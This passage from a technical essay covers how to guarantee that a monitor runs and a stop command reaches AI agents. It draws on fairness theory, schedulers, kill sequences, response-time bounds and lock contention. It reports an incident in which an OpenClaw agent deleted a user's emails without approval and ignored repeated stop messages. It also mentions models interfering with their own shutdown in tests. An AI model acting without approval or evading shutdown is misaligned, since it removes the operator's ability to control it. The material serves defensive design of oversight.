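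Even a correct proof about a model may not carry over to the finished product. *Keep it Fair* (Prehn and Mennicke, 2017) describes two systems that can both produce any sequence of the actions a and b. If a means "the monitor runs" and b means "an agent acts", then the monitor can always run in the first system, so strong fairness rules out an endless series of agent actions. The second system can enter a state where only agents can act, and from then on an endless series of agent actions is fair. Only the first system guarantees the monitor a turn, but both can produce the same logs, so comparing the product's logs with the model's can't establish that the guarantee still holds.

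Some proofs rely on fairness because it is part of the model they use. *Consensus using Asynchronous Failure Detectors* (Lynch and Sastry, 2015) uses the I/O automaton, a widely used model of asynchronous systems. In this model, an infinite execution is fair if each task either runs infinitely often or is disabled infinitely often, which is weak fairness. Components also can't refuse an input. If the engineer models a stop command as an input, the proof assumes that every agent accepts it, but a real agent may leave the command unread.

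A computer-checked proof still depends on such assumptions. *Formally Verified Liveness with Multiparty Session Types in Rocq* (2026) presents a machine-checked proof that every request to communicate eventually gets an answer, assuming that whenever two participants are both ready to communicate with each other, they eventually do. Someone still has to verify that the real system satisfies this assumption.

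### What a reachability check proves

Model-checking software can often establish that a system can still reach a stop from every state it can enter. Suppose the system has finitely many states and the engineer treats every step in its diagram as a separate task. Van Glabbeek and Höfner proved that strong fairness then guarantees a goal if and only if the goal stays reachable from every state the system can enter.

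The proof uses each state's distance from the goal, which is the number of steps on the shortest route. An infinite run through finitely many states must visit at least one of them infinitely often. Suppose one such state is at distance 3. A step from there to distance 2 is enabled infinitely often, so strong fairness requires the run to take it infinitely often. The run therefore also visits a state at distance 2 infinitely often. By the same argument, it reaches distance 1 and then the goal. A finite run can't end short of the goal either, because a step towards it would still be enabled. Conversely, if the system can enter a state with no route to the goal, no reasonable fairness assumption can guarantee that it reaches the goal.

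The theorem gives a misleading result for the shop. If the model lets the scheduler pick the monitor whenever an agent releases the lock, the monitor's turn stays reachable from every state, and strong fairness guarantees that the turn comes. But the real scheduler puts refunds first and never picks the monitor, so the theorem's assumption is false for this scheduler, even though the theorem is correct.

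Van Glabbeek (2019), in *Ensuring Liveness Properties of Distributed Systems*, gives a similar example from wireless networks. In a reasonable model of such a network, connections can appear or disappear at any time, so it always remains possible for a message to arrive. Under a very strong fairness assumption, one can then "prove" that it does arrive, even if the sender and receiver never have a working connection. The same reasoning would lead us to conclude that a stop command reaches agents that have permanently lost their network connection.

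A reachability check is more useful when it fails, because it shows that the engineer has to change the design. If the system can enter a state from which no stop is reachable, such as a deadlock over the lock that the stop command needs, even a fair scheduler can't make it stop. Passing the check guarantees less in a system with infinitely many states. If the model counts every refund ever made, a run may never return to the same state. Each individual step is then enabled at most once, so strong fairness, which applies only to steps enabled infinitely often, doesn't guarantee a stop.

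### When a fairness assumption is warranted

Van Glabbeek and Höfner argue that fairness assumptions are unwarranted by default. Assuming fairness essentially means assuming that anyone who tries something often enough will eventually succeed, and nothing known about the physical world supports this. Van Glabbeek gives the example of Bart, who wants a beer in a bar where nobody queues. The bartender could serve him at any moment, but other customers may always be served first.

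The usual defence of fairness appeals to probability. If the monitor has a 1 in 10 chance of getting the lock each time it becomes free, the chance of missing it 100 times in a row is only about 1 in 38,000. Van Glabbeek replies that the chance may shrink over time. Suppose the shop keeps adding agents, so that the monitor's chance is 1 in 4 on the first attempt, 1 in 9 on the second, 1 in 16 on the third, and so on. It could succeed on every attempt, yet the probability that it never does is

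3/4 × 8/9 × 15/16 × … = 1/2

He adds that engineers often include an event in a model without knowing whether it has any chance of happening. In the shop, the monitor has no chance of running while refunds are waiting, because of the priority rule.

A referee of van Glabbeek's paper objected that such a model is wrong, because if a system may run where the good event can never happen, the diagram should include a state in which that event is impossible. Van Glabbeek answered that a model should not depend on the environment in which the system will later run. His view is safer for a vendor, who can't know how each customer will configure the scheduler. The shop's own engineers do know, so the referee's advice is useful to them. If they include the priority rule in their model, the check will find the run in which the monitor starves and will correctly fail.

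Dijkstra's *Position paper on "fairness"* (1987) rejects fairness for a different reason. Dijkstra calls an obligation "void" if nobody can detect a failure to fulfil it. A promise of fairness is void because no finite test can refute it, as with any "eventually" requirement. Schneider and Lamport (1988), in *Another Position Paper on Fairness*, replied that the same argument would make it meaningless to require a program to terminate. Lamport later added that the real case for fairness is its usefulness in reasoning about concurrent systems.

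Fairness can be useful in a proof but a poor term in a contract. A buyer should instead ask for a specific scheduling rule, such as first come, first served, because a single log of a later request being served before the monitor's is enough to show that the supplier broke it.

When a scheduler follows such a rule, the engineer no longer has to assume that it is fair. Van Glabbeek's examples of fair schedulers in practical use include first-come-first-served queues, round robin, the fair queueing of network routers, and the Completely Fair Scheduler, which was the default in Linux for years. If the shop handed out its lock first come, first served, only the processes already in the queue could go before the monitor. The engineer would still have to assume that each of them eventually releases the lock, but that assumption covers a few known programs rather than every future choice of the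 scheduler. Each resource needs its own rule, because a fair processor scheduler does not help a monitor that starves at the rate limiter.

Engineers must assume fairness when a communication channel is unreliable. The alternating bit protocol, a classic method of sending messages over such a channel, resends each message until an acknowledgement comes back. No protocol can work if the channel loses every message, so van Glabbeek and Höfner accept a fairness assumption here, which lets engineers check the protocol for other flaws. The shop could make the same assumption about a stop command that it keeps resending over a network with random losses. The assumption would be false if someone had cut the cable or blocked the agents' address.

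Other steps depend on people or outside services. Van Glabbeek's example is a vending machine that can guarantee a pretzel for every coin, but not that anyone will insert another coin. He therefore attaches to each guarantee a list of actions that the environment may block. The shop's list should include the operator pressing the stop button and the provider answering a model call. A vendor's guarantee that holds only when this list is empty assumes that the operator always presses the button and the provider always answers.

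The engineer also has to check that a component cannot satisfy its specification by making an assumption false. *Realizability Is Not Enough* (2026) describes this risk in robot supervisors, which are control programs that software generates from a specification. In one formulation, a supervisor has to reach its goal only if the robot's repeated attempts at an action eventually succeed. If the supervisor stopped trying after one failure, the action would stay pending forever, the assumption would be false, and the supervisor would no longer have to reach the goal. Similarly, if the scheduler in the shop had to run the monitor only on condition that agents keep releasing the lock, it could suspend an agent that holds the lock and satisfy its specification without ever running the monitor.

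### Assumptions for common designs

For each design, the table gives the weakest of the five assumptions under which the monitor eventually runs or the stop command eventually gets through.

| Design | What the monitor or stop waits for | Weakest sufficient assumption | Who must supply it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One program alternates between agent steps and checks | The end of the agent's current step | Progress | The machine that runs the program |
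| Monitor on its own machine, with its own copy of the log | Its own processor | Justness | The operator, by keeping other work off the machine |
| Stop flag in memory where reads can't delay a write | The memory cell | Justness | The memory or data store |
| Stop flag in a store that handles one access at a time | A gap between the agents' accesses | Weak fairness if each access is a single step, otherwise strong weak fairness | The store's scheduler |
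| Monitor that stays in the queue for a lock or model call | The lock or a free slot | Strong weak fairness, provided every holder lets go | The scheduler, for example through round robin, and every process that holds the lock or slot |
| Monitor that gives up and asks again later | A lock or slot that is free while it is asking | Strong fairness, provided this happens again and again | A scheduler that remembers which processes it has passed over |
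| Stop command that the operator's system keeps resending over an unreliable network | A message that gets through | Strong fairness of the channel | The network |
| Monitor or stop that needs an agent to hand something over | The agent's cooperation | Weak fairness if each agent turn is a single step, otherwise strong weak fairness; neither is warranted | The agent itself |

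## Remove the need for the agents' cooperation

If a stop takes effect only when an agent reads a message, the agent can delay it forever, however fair the scheduler is. In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, tried this kind of stop and one that acts on the agent's process from outside. She had connected an OpenClaw agent on a Mac mini to her email and told it to suggest what to archive or delete, but not to act until she agreed. *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026) reports that this had worked for weeks in a test inbox. Her real inbox was much larger. Yue explained in a post, reproduced by Willison (2026), that its size triggered compaction, in which the software condenses older parts of a conversation to make room, and that her instruction was lost.

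The agent began deleting emails. In the screenshot that Willison describes, Yue asked at 6:00 pm what it was doing, then wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent carried on, and she could not stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini. She later told the agent that it had stopped only when she "killed all the processes on the host", according to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*. The accounts all rest on Yue's posts, but they differ on the damage. Goldman writes that the agents deleted her entire inbox, whereas AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt to delete emails.

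OpenClaw already had a separate path for stop commands, which ended the agent's run without going through the model. But the code change *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases* shows that this path had recognised only "/stop" and six single words, including "stop" and "abort", and only when the command was the whole message. None of Yue's messages matched. If she was using that code, "STOP OPENCLAW" went to the agent as ordinary conversation, though "stop" alone would have ended the run. This is an inference, since the accounts don't give her version or settings.

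The change added "stop openclaw" and "stop don't do anything" to the list, and release notes published just after the incident also list "do not do that" (OpenClaw, 2026). The current list, in OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run*, has 20 English phrases. It doesn't include "stop deleting my emails" or "wait", which was one of the original six words. A button is safer than any list because a frightened operator doesn't have to remember the right words.

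### Five ways to deliver a stop

| Way to stop an agent | What has to happen on the agent's side | Where the stop can wait forever |
|---|---|---|
| Message in its conversation | The agent reaches its next model call, and the model obeys | A tool call that never returns, or a model that carries on |
| Flag that it polls | The agent's program reaches its next check and reads the new value | A step between checks that never ends, or a write that reads keep delaying |
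| Cancellation | The program handles the request and finishes cleaning up | A blocked event loop, or clean-up code that never ends |
| Operating-system kill | Nothing in the agent's own code | Uninterruptible sleep |
| Removal of power or network | Nothing | The command's route to the switch |

A message is the weakest of these. According to OpenClaw's *Steering queue*, a message sent while an agent is working doesn't interrupt a tool call that has started. If the agent has launched several calls in parallel, the message waits for all of them, and by default it has no delivery deadline. GitHub's *steering and queueing* describes similar behaviour in its own software and calls such messages "best-effort". A message that the software hasn't processed by the end of the agent's turn moves to the queue for the next one. OpenClaw warns that asking an agent in ordinary language to stop doesn't confirm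 that the work has stopped.

Ordinary code reads a polled flag, so the check does not depend on the model's judgment, but that code has to run. The shop's agents check the flag only when they take the database lock, so an agent waiting for a model call that never returns will never reach the next check.

Cancellation is a request for the running program to abandon its work. Many agent frameworks handle such requests in an event loop, a single thread that runs one task until it gives up control before starting another. If a task starts an endless calculation, it blocks the loop, and the code that would act on a cancellation never runs, even if the request has already arrived. OpenClaw's *Command queue* describes a queue of this general type, which runs inside the main process without background worker threads.

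Cancellation can also end the wait for a task without stopping the task. In OpenClaw, interrupting an agent that is waiting for a background command leaves the command running. Under OpenClaw's instructions, the user stops it by asking the agent to run a kill command, which again depends on the agent's cooperation.

The operating system can kill an agent's process without the agent's cooperation. On Linux and macOS, a program can't catch or ignore the strongest kill signal. The kill may still be delayed if the process is in uninterruptible sleep, typically while it waits for a disk or a network file server. If the server never responds, the process may never die. While it waits, it runs none of its own code, so it can't start new actions, but it may keep its locks. An engineer who waits for every process to exit before releasing those locks could therefore wait forever.

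A kill signal also reaches only the processes it targets, and the process that sends it needs processor time and permission. The sender should therefore run under an account that the agents can't control, with a share of processor time that they can't use up.

Cutting the power works even on a frozen machine, as long as the command reaches the power switch. The command may never arrive if it travels over the agents' own congested network. Cutting the network connection is less disruptive, but the agent can keep changing local files, and outside services may still carry out requests the agent has already sent.

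The methods work best in sequence. The shop could request cancellation, wait 5 seconds, kill whatever is still running, wait 2 more seconds, and then cut the machine's network connection. This gives cooperative agents time to finish a write cleanly, and an agent that ignores the request has only 7 seconds before the network cut. The timer has to run outside the agents' processes, or a blocked event loop could hold up the sequence.

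### Why a fair scheduler is hard to build from shared parts

Many systems will still use a flag or a lock for the first, gentle step. In the earlier example, agents delay a stop flag just by reading it. The same difficulty appears in the theory of concurrent programs, so it is not limited to one data store.

CCS, the Calculus of Communicating Systems, is a small formal language that the computer scientist Robin Milner introduced for describing processes that run side by side. Two processes interact through a handshake, a step that both take at the same moment. Van Glabbeek and Höfner (2015), in *CCS*, asked whether this language can express a fair scheduler. Their scheduler receives requests of two kinds, r₁ and r₂, and must eventually carry out the matching task, t₁ or t₂:

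G(rᵢ → F tᵢ), for i = 1, 2

They proved that no CCS program meets the specification under progress and justness alone. Even a simple round robin is out of reach.

Suppose r₁ is a request from the shop's monitor and r₂ a request from an agent. The scheduler has just served an agent and should now see whether the monitor wants a turn. Three obvious designs fail:

- The scheduler waits for the monitor's request. If the monitor has nothing to ask, the agents wait forever.
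- The scheduler can either accept the monitor's request or move on. Nothing in CCS stops it from moving on every time.
- The monitor leaves its request in a mailbox, and the scheduler looks inside. Looking is a handshake that occupies the mailbox, so the mailbox may be busy whenever the monitor tries to use it.

The proof also excludes every other design. It translates CCS programs into Petri nets, diagrams in which each step uses up tokens that stand for resources, and shows that no net of the relevant kind is a fair scheduler. The problem would be easy if the engineer assumed weak fairness, but that is what the scheduler is supposed to provide.

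Peterson's algorithm and Dekker's, an older method for two processes, would both yield fair schedulers, so CCS can't represent them correctly without a fairness assumption either. Van Glabbeek and Höfner found four papers that claimed to prove, in languages like CCS, that every waiting process gets its turn. Only one assumed fairness, and the other three didn't establish the right property. So if a vendor presents a similar proof for a monitor, the auditor should ask where the fairness comes from.

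Real computers run round-robin schedulers, so the theorem doesn't rule out fair scheduling in practice. Van Glabbeek traces the difficulty to two assumptions built into CCS, atomicity and speed independence. Atomicity here means that each read or write takes some time and that two of them can't overlap on the same variable. Speed independence means that the design may assume nothing about the processes' relative speeds. He argues that mutual exclusion without starvation is impossible under both assumptions unless one also assumes fairness. An engineer can avoid this result by dropping either atomicity or speed independence.

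### Reads that don't delay writes

*Liveness analysis in process algebras* (Bouwman, 2018) shows the effect of atomicity by following one run of Peterson's algorithm. Process A must set a variable, readyA, to true before it can enter its critical section. Process B signals that it is ready, gives A priority and reads readyA, which is still false. B therefore enters its own critical section, leaves it and starts again. Every time A is about to write, B reads the variable first. Justness permits this run whenever reads can delay a write.

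The run is no longer possible if the model treats the variable's value as a signal, which a reader can observe without occupying the variable. A's write is then the only step that involves readyA. It stays enabled and nothing interferes with it, so justness requires it to happen. Van Glabbeek notes that neither signals nor justness is enough alone. Bouwman proposed a simpler way to get the same result, which leaves the language unchanged and marks certain actions as reads that don't occupy anything. Researchers later used that approach to verify Peterson's algorithm with the model checker mCRL2.

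Real memory can avoid the delay by letting a read and a write overlap, or by letting a write abort a read in progress and then restarting the read.

### Pauses that let the stop in

The other option is to give up speed independence. Van Glabbeek added time-outs to a process algebra, which let a process wait before acting, and used them to model Peterson's algorithm. In this model, no process starves even though reads and writes still block each other. The proof needs only progress, not justness.

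In the shop, the data store could make every agent pause between accesses. Suppose three agents each use the store for at most 1 millisecond and then have to stay away for at least 50 milliseconds. A waiting stop command runs as soon as the store is free. At worst, each agent uses the store once before the command, which then runs after 3 milliseconds, when all three agents are pausing.

This reasoning depends on actual speeds. With 60 agents, the first would be ready to use the store again before the last had finished, and the store might never be free. The same could happen if a failing disk slowed each access from 1 millisecond to 30. The store must also enforce the pause, because an agent relied on to pause voluntarily might not.

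### Checking algorithms under six kinds of memory

Engineers often take a mutual exclusion algorithm from a textbook without checking what kind of memory it needs. *Just Verification of Mutual Exclusion Algorithms* (CONCUR 2025) used mCRL2 to check whether each algorithm prevents two threads from being in the critical section together, and whether it is free of deadlock and starvation. It assumed justness throughout and varied the behaviour of the registers, the shared variables through which threads communicate.

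| Memory model | Can a read delay a write? | Can a write delay a read? | What a read returns if it overlaps a write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-blocking, safe registers | No | No | Any value the register can hold |
| Non-blocking, regular registers | No | No | The old value or one being written |
| Non-blocking, atomic registers | No | No | A value consistent with doing the operations one at a time |
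| Non-blocking reads only | No | Yes | They can't overlap |
| Blocking, but reads can overlap each other | Yes | Yes | They can't overlap |
| Fully blocking | Yes | Yes | They can't overlap |

The researchers found that several of the algorithms violated a property in some executions, and they suggested repairs for some of these algorithms. They had earlier shown that Szymanski's flag algorithm can let two threads into the critical section at once when its registers are not atomic, even in a version adapted to use only true-or-false variables. If van Glabbeek's argument is right, no algorithm that has to work at all speeds can succeed in the last two rows of the table, because a read can delay a write there.

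These checks can find errors that people miss in written proofs, but they cover only small systems. The study used three threads, so it would miss a failure that needs four. It could not check Lamport's bakery algorithm, in which waiting processes take numbers that can grow without limit, because the model checker needs a finite number of states. It also did not test how the algorithms behave when a thread fails or is shut down. That omission matters if the stop command kills an agent that is waiting for a lock.

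A simple stop flag is easier to get right than a full algorithm. Suppose the flag sits in a safe register and changes only once, from "run" to "stop". An agent that reads it during the change may see either value, so it either halts slightly early or takes one more step and finds "stop" at a later check. Rewriting the flag when its value hasn't changed is more dangerous. If the operator's software rewrites "run" every second, a read that overlaps one of these writes could return "stop" and halt an agent for no reason.

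### When a written flag becomes visible

Even after the write has succeeded, the agent may keep seeing the old value. *Towards Proving Liveness on Weak Memory (Extended Version)* illustrates this with two threads. The first frees a lock and then changes a variable, sig, to signal this. If the second finds the lock taken, it keeps reading sig until the value changes. If the first thread finishes but the memory never delivers the new value of sig, the second thread reads forever, even though it gets plenty of turns on the processor.

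Memory fairness excludes this run. It is weak fairness for the memory's internal steps, such as making a new value visible to another thread. A fair processor scheduler doesn't guarantee it, because those steps don't belong to either thread.

The paper's proof method treats deliveries as "helpful" steps towards the goal. The prover defines a measure of the remaining distance and shows that no step increases it, each helpful step reduces it, and a helpful step is always available until the goal is reached. If the measure can't fall forever, the system must eventually reach the goal. The paper uses this method to prove that the ticket lock, in which each thread takes a number and waits for its turn, is free of starvation under two weak memory models for any number of threads.

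The shop's engineers would normally use their programming language's synchronisation operations to get visibility. An ordinary variable can be risky, because the compiler may produce code that reads it once before a loop and never again. A similar problem arises between machines if agents read the flag from a copy of the database. If the connection to the copy breaks, the copy could still hold "run" an hour after the original was set to "stop". A test that only confirms the write to the original would still pass.

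### The scheduler as an opponent

Fairness assumptions rule out a scheduler that works systematically against the monitor. A more demanding approach is to treat the scheduler as an opponent in a game and check whether the monitor can force a stop whatever the opponent does. Van Glabbeek similarly argues that when any model leaves a choice open, something outside the model makes that choice and may always choose badly, which theorists call demonic choice.

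Adobbati, Bernardinello and Pomello (2021), in *Asynchronous Games on Petri Nets and ATL*, define a game of this kind between a group of users and an environment. They state goals in alternating-time temporal logic, which adds to the G and F of ordinary temporal logic a way to express what a group can force. The shop's requirement would be

⟨⟨monitor⟩⟩ F stopped

This means the monitor has a strategy (a rule for choosing its moves) that leads to a stop in every play. A reachability check tests only whether some sequence of moves leads to a stop, even if the opponent would have to act against its own interest.

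For a finite system in which one player moves at a time, software can work backwards to find out whether the monitor can force the agents to stop. It starts with the set of states in which the agents have stopped. It then adds each state where the monitor has a move into the set, and each state where all of the opponent's moves lead into it, and repeats this until no more states can be added. The monitor can force a stop from exactly the states in the final set.

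In the original shop, the lock is free and the opponent chooses who takes it next. The opponent can keep giving it to agent A, which leads back to the same situation each time, so the state never enters the set and the monitor loses. Now suppose the lock is first come, first served, and three agents are ahead of the monitor. The number ahead falls each time one of them finishes, and the opponent can't reverse this, so the monitor wins as long as each agent releases the lock.

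An agent that keeps the lock can still block the monitor. The engineer can give the monitor a way to prevent this, such as killing any process that has held the lock for more than 10 seconds. This works only if the database releases a dead process's lock and the monitor has its own processor time.

Auditors should examine the rules of the game as closely as its result. Adobbati and colleagues in effect assume weak fairness for the monitor. They also assume that users always know the full state of the system, but a real monitor may not know which agent holds a lock on another machine. Auditors should ask for a strategy that works without either assumption. Killing a process after 10 seconds comes close, since it requires only a clock and the process's name.

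The agents should also be treated as part of the opponent, because they influence the load. If they can start unlimited subagents, a first-come-first-served queue may contain thousands of requests when the monitor joins it, so no deadline can be guaranteed. A queue with limited space can be worse, because it can lose messages. By default, OpenClaw keeps at most 20 waiting messages per session, and when the queue overflows it drops the oldest and keeps a short summary. Another setting rejects the newest message instead. A stop sent as an ordinary message could therefore be dropped or rejected before any agent read it.

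An agent can delay the monitor without being hostile. A runaway loop makes the most requests just when the operator needs to stop it, so the monitor's waiting times in a normal week don't reliably predict its waiting times in an emergency. Models have also interfered with their own shutdown in tests, which is another reason not to treat the agents' effect on the load as random. The monitor should therefore be able to run even if the agents make as many requests as the system allows.

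## Bound the wait for processors, model calls and locks

A monitor that needs no cooperation from the agents still shares processors, model calls and locks with them. Strong fairness guarantees only that the monitor eventually gets each resource. To guarantee that the monitor checks every write within c seconds, the engineer has to calculate the longest possible wait for each resource and add up the waits.

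The shop's monitor shares processor time and a database lock with the agents. Its model calls also use shared resources. A provider usually limits the requests and tokens (pieces of text) that a customer can send per minute, and the shop may set its own total token budget. If the monitor and the agents use the same GPU (the chip that runs the model), their requests also share its batches. According to *Asymptotic Optimality of cμ-Rule for LLM Inference Scheduling under Memory Constraint* (2026), modern serving software processes a batch of requests in each GPU step, and a new request can join only when a step ends. Requests also share the GPU's memory, so the monitor may still have to wait after the step ends.

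Such sharing can cause failures even when there is enough capacity for everyone. *HiveMind* (Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues, 2026) describes running 11 coding agents at once through one account key. Three failed with connection errors, each after using about 45,000 tokens. The researchers believe that starting the agents five seconds apart would have let all 11 finish. A monitor using that key could have failed in the same way.

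### Calculating the longest wait

Engineers who build flight software and other systems with strict deadlines use response-time analysis to calculate such waits. Audsley, Burns and colleagues (1993), in *Applying New Scheduling Theory to Static Priority Pre-emptive Scheduling*, give the method for tasks that share one processor and have fixed priorities. For the monitor, the formula is

R = C + B + Σ ⌈R/T_j⌉ · C_j

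- R is the longest time from when a check is ready to run until it finishes.
- C is the most processing time that one check needs.
- B is the longest time that lower-priority work can block the check, for example because it can't be interrupted.
- The sum covers every task j with a higher priority than the monitor. C_j is the most processing time that one request from j needs, and T_j is the shortest time between two of its requests.
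- ⌈R/T_j⌉ is R/T_j rounded up to a whole number. It is the largest number of requests that j can make while the check is waiting or running.

R appears on both sides because a longer wait gives higher-priority tasks time to make more requests. To solve the equation, the engineer starts with a low guess for R, calculates the right-hand side, and uses the result as the next guess, repeating until the result stops changing.

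Suppose the shop runs its own model on one GPU, and a check needs 0.2 seconds. The GPU also runs low-priority sales reports in uninterruptible batches of up to 1.5 seconds. If the monitor has top priority, the worst case is a batch that starts just before the check is ready, so R = 0.2 + 1.5 = 1.7 seconds. The reports can delay a check only once, because the scheduler won't start another low-priority batch while the check is waiting.

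Now suppose two streams of agent requests have priority over the monitor, and each uses 0.4 seconds of GPU time every second. The equation becomes

R = 1.7 + 0.8 · ⌈R⌉

Starting from 1.7 seconds, repeating the calculation gives 3.3, 4.9, 5.7, 6.5, 7.3, 8.1 and 8.9. The result then stays at 8.9, so a check takes at most 8.9 seconds. With a third stream, the agents need 1.2 seconds of GPU time every second, so the results keep growing and no bound exists.

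Small changes to B can change the bound a lot. If the shop cuts the longest report batch from 1.5 seconds to 0.5, the bound with two streams falls from 8.9 seconds to 3.9. Each second cut from the batch takes five off the bound because the agents leave only a fifth of each second free for other work. *Asymptotic Optimality of cμ-Rule for LLM Inference Scheduling under Memory Constraint* reports tests on an NVIDIA H800 GPU in which the length of a step grew roughly in proportion to the prompt tokens in it and to the amount of stored context it had to read. This suggests that the shop can reduce B by limiting both.

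The formula also assumes that each check finishes before the next is due. If R is 8.9 seconds, the shop might start a check every 10 seconds. A write that lands just after a check reads the log waits 10 seconds for the next check and then up to 8.9 seconds for that check's result, so c is 18.9 seconds. At top priority, the monitor could start a check every 2 seconds, and c would be 3.7 seconds.

### Making the inputs hold

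The bound holds only if the numbers in it are right. Agents can make model calls at any time, so T_j is a real minimum only if a rate limiter holds back requests that come too early. The limiter should sit directly in front of the GPU, because a request delayed after leaving the limiter can arrive just before the next one. Audsley and colleagues call this release jitter and account for it by replacing R/T_j with (R + J_j)/T_j, where J_j is the longest such delay. If requests in both agent streams can be delayed by up to 0.4 seconds, the bound rises from 8.9 to 10.5 seconds.

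The scheduler can also add delay. *MESC* (2024), which applies response-time analysis to hardware accelerators, considers a scheduler that checks for new tasks at regular intervals. A task that arrives just after a check may have to wait a full interval longer.

Agents also pause mid-task while a tool runs, which the basic formula doesn't allow for. *A Note on Modeling Self-Suspending Time as Blocking Time in Real-Time Systems* (2016) proves that an engineer can safely count such pauses as blocking time if the response time still fits within the task's period. An agent that waits ten minutes for a person to reply is unlikely to meet this condition. It is simpler to treat each model call as a separate request and limit how often calls can arrive.

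The monitor's processing time can change too. In *Strait*, Zhao and Georgantas (2026) gave a small image-recognition model high priority on an NVIDIA GPU while a heavier language model ran beside it at low priority. In one case, the high-priority model took more than 3.6 times as long as it did alone. The GPU's priority setting is only a hint to the hardware, and commodity GPUs may be unable to interrupt work that has started. The researchers' scheduler, which predicts this interference, cut the rate of missed deadlines for high-priority work by 1.02 to 11.18 percentage points, but it does not guarantee that every deadline is met. The shop should run one batch at a time or measure C with the heaviest possible workload running alongside.

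An agent can also increase C by writing very long log entries. The shop should limit the text in each check and count any extra checks this requires when it calculates c.

The shop can't calculate a bound on the wait for a model call when the provider doesn't disclose how it schedules requests, even if answers usually arrive quickly. The shop can instead host a small model itself for the monitor, or set a time limit and decide in advance what happens when an answer is late.

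### Priority inversion and the Mars Pathfinder resets

Even a high-priority task can wait indefinitely for a lock that a low-priority task holds, as happened on NASA's Mars Pathfinder spacecraft in 1997. *What really happened on Mars?* (Reeves, 1997) is a first-hand account by the leader of the spacecraft's software team. The spacecraft had one processor, which repeated a cycle of work every 0.125 seconds.

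1. A low-priority task that handled weather data took a lock inside the operating system.
2. Several medium-priority tasks interrupted it before it could release the lock.
3. A high-priority task that distributed data to the other tasks needed the lock and had to wait.
4. The medium-priority tasks didn't need the lock, so they kept running. The weather task got no processor time and couldn't release it.
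5. A task with even higher priority woke up to prepare the next cycle. It found that the data task had not finished and reset the computer.

Each reset cancelled the rest of the day's planned activities. The checking task ran on time. It had almost the highest priority in the system, and it did not have to wait for the lock that delayed the data task.

The problem is called priority inversion, because the high-priority task in effect waits for tasks that should give way to it. Sha, Rajkumar and Lehoczky (1990), in *Priority Inheritance Protocols*, had already analysed a solution, priority inheritance. A low-priority task that holds a lock needed by a more important task inherits that task's priority until it releases the lock. On Pathfinder, the weather task would have run ahead of the medium-priority tasks and released the lock. They proved that, as long as no deadlock occurs, each lower-priority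 task can then block a given job for at most one critical section. This gives the engineer a finite value for B.

The original description of priority inheritance contains a subtle error that matters to implementers. In it, a task leaving a critical section returns to the priority it had when it entered. If the task still holds a second lock that another important task is waiting for, this priority is too low, and the inversion comes back. The task should keep the highest priority among the tasks it is still blocking.

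Inheritance also doesn't prevent deadlocks, but the same paper's priority ceiling protocol does, and it reduces the wait to a single critical section. Each lock has a ceiling, the highest priority of any task that may use it. A task can take a free lock only if its priority is above the ceilings of all locks that other tasks hold. The engineer therefore has to know in advance which tasks may use each lock, and this is difficult when agents choose their tools as they go.

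Reeves reports that his team reproduced the failure on the ground in less than 18 hours and fixed it by turning on priority inheritance, which the operating system's supplier had left off by default for speed. The team had seen the problem before landing but could not reproduce it then, and its pre-launch tests used less data than the spacecraft later collected. Developers who test a monitor only at normal load could miss a similar fault.

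Priority inheritance is harder to apply to agents. Suppose agent A holds the database lock while it waits in a queue for a model call, and the monitor needs the lock. The model queue would have to move A forward because the monitor is waiting for the database lock, but the queue and the database are usually separate products that don't share this information. A higher priority also wouldn't shorten the model call itself, which takes seconds to minutes according to *Position* (2026). If A can hold the lock during a 60-second call, B is at least 60 seconds whatever the monitor's priority. The shop should make agents release their locks before they call a model.

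### Retries when many agents write

Without the lock, the data may change while the model is working. A common solution is optimistic concurrency control. Each agent notes a record's version number when it reads the record, and the database accepts the agent's change only if the version number is still the same. Otherwise the agent has to start again. No agent waits for a lock, but other agents' changes can keep forcing the same agent to start again.

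Khan (2026), in *S-Bus*, measures how often this happens with software that applies the method to agents. If each try fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of success within K tries is

1 − p^K

With 16 agents writing to the same record, p was 0.856. The default limit of five tries then gives a 54% chance of success, and a 95% chance takes 20 tries. (The paper prints 47% and 19, but its own formula gives 54% and 20.) In a larger experiment, the conflict rate rose with the number of agents and then fell:

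| Agents writing to one record | Share of tries that failed | Chance of success within 5 tries | Tries needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.676 | 86% | 8 |
| 8 | 0.790 | 69% | 13 |
| 16 | 0.869 | 50% | 22 |
| 32 | 0.870 | 50% | 22 |
| 64 | 0.747 | 77% | 11 |

The last two columns follow from the formula; the paper itself lists 28 tries for 32 agents and 12 for 64. It attributes the lower conflict rate at 64 agents to the server becoming so busy that it spaces out the agents' requests.

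*Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) also notes that retries take much more time and computation for an agent than for a database, because the agent may have to call the model again. If each try takes 10 seconds, 20 tries take more than three minutes. Khan's *S-Bus* paper observes that any finite limit on tries rules out endless starvation. But the limit works by making the process give up, so a monitor that reaches it skips a check.

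The formula is also too optimistic when conflicts come in clusters. Suppose the shop alternates between long quiet periods, when 71.2% of tries fail, and equally long busy periods, when all of them fail. The average failure rate is still 85.6%. A monitor that makes its five tries within one period succeeds 82% of the time if the period is quiet and never if it is busy, or 41% of the time overall. Extra tries can't raise this above 50% unless some of them fall in a different period, so the paper's recommendation to allow at least twice as many tries when conflicts cluster wouldn't be enough in this example. A runaway agent could cause such a busy period.

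It is better if the monitor does not have to compete with the agents to write. Giving it its own record is not enough, because S-Bus also rejects a change if any other record the writer has read has since been updated. In one test, four agents each wrote to their own record and read all four. With this check switched off, 590 of 639 changes relied on outdated information. A monitor that constantly reads the agents' records would have most of its verdicts rejected for the same reason.

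The monitor can avoid this by checking a fixed copy of the log and stating which entries its verdict covers. A verdict that entries up to 4,017 are fine remains true when entry 4,018 arrives, so the database can accept it without a version check. Some agent systems already give each agent a private copy of the data and merge the copies at the end, according to Lyu and colleagues. A monitor's copy is simpler because it doesn't need to be merged. The stop command shouldn't depend on a version check either, since it has to take effect whatever else has changed.

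### Schedulers built for agents

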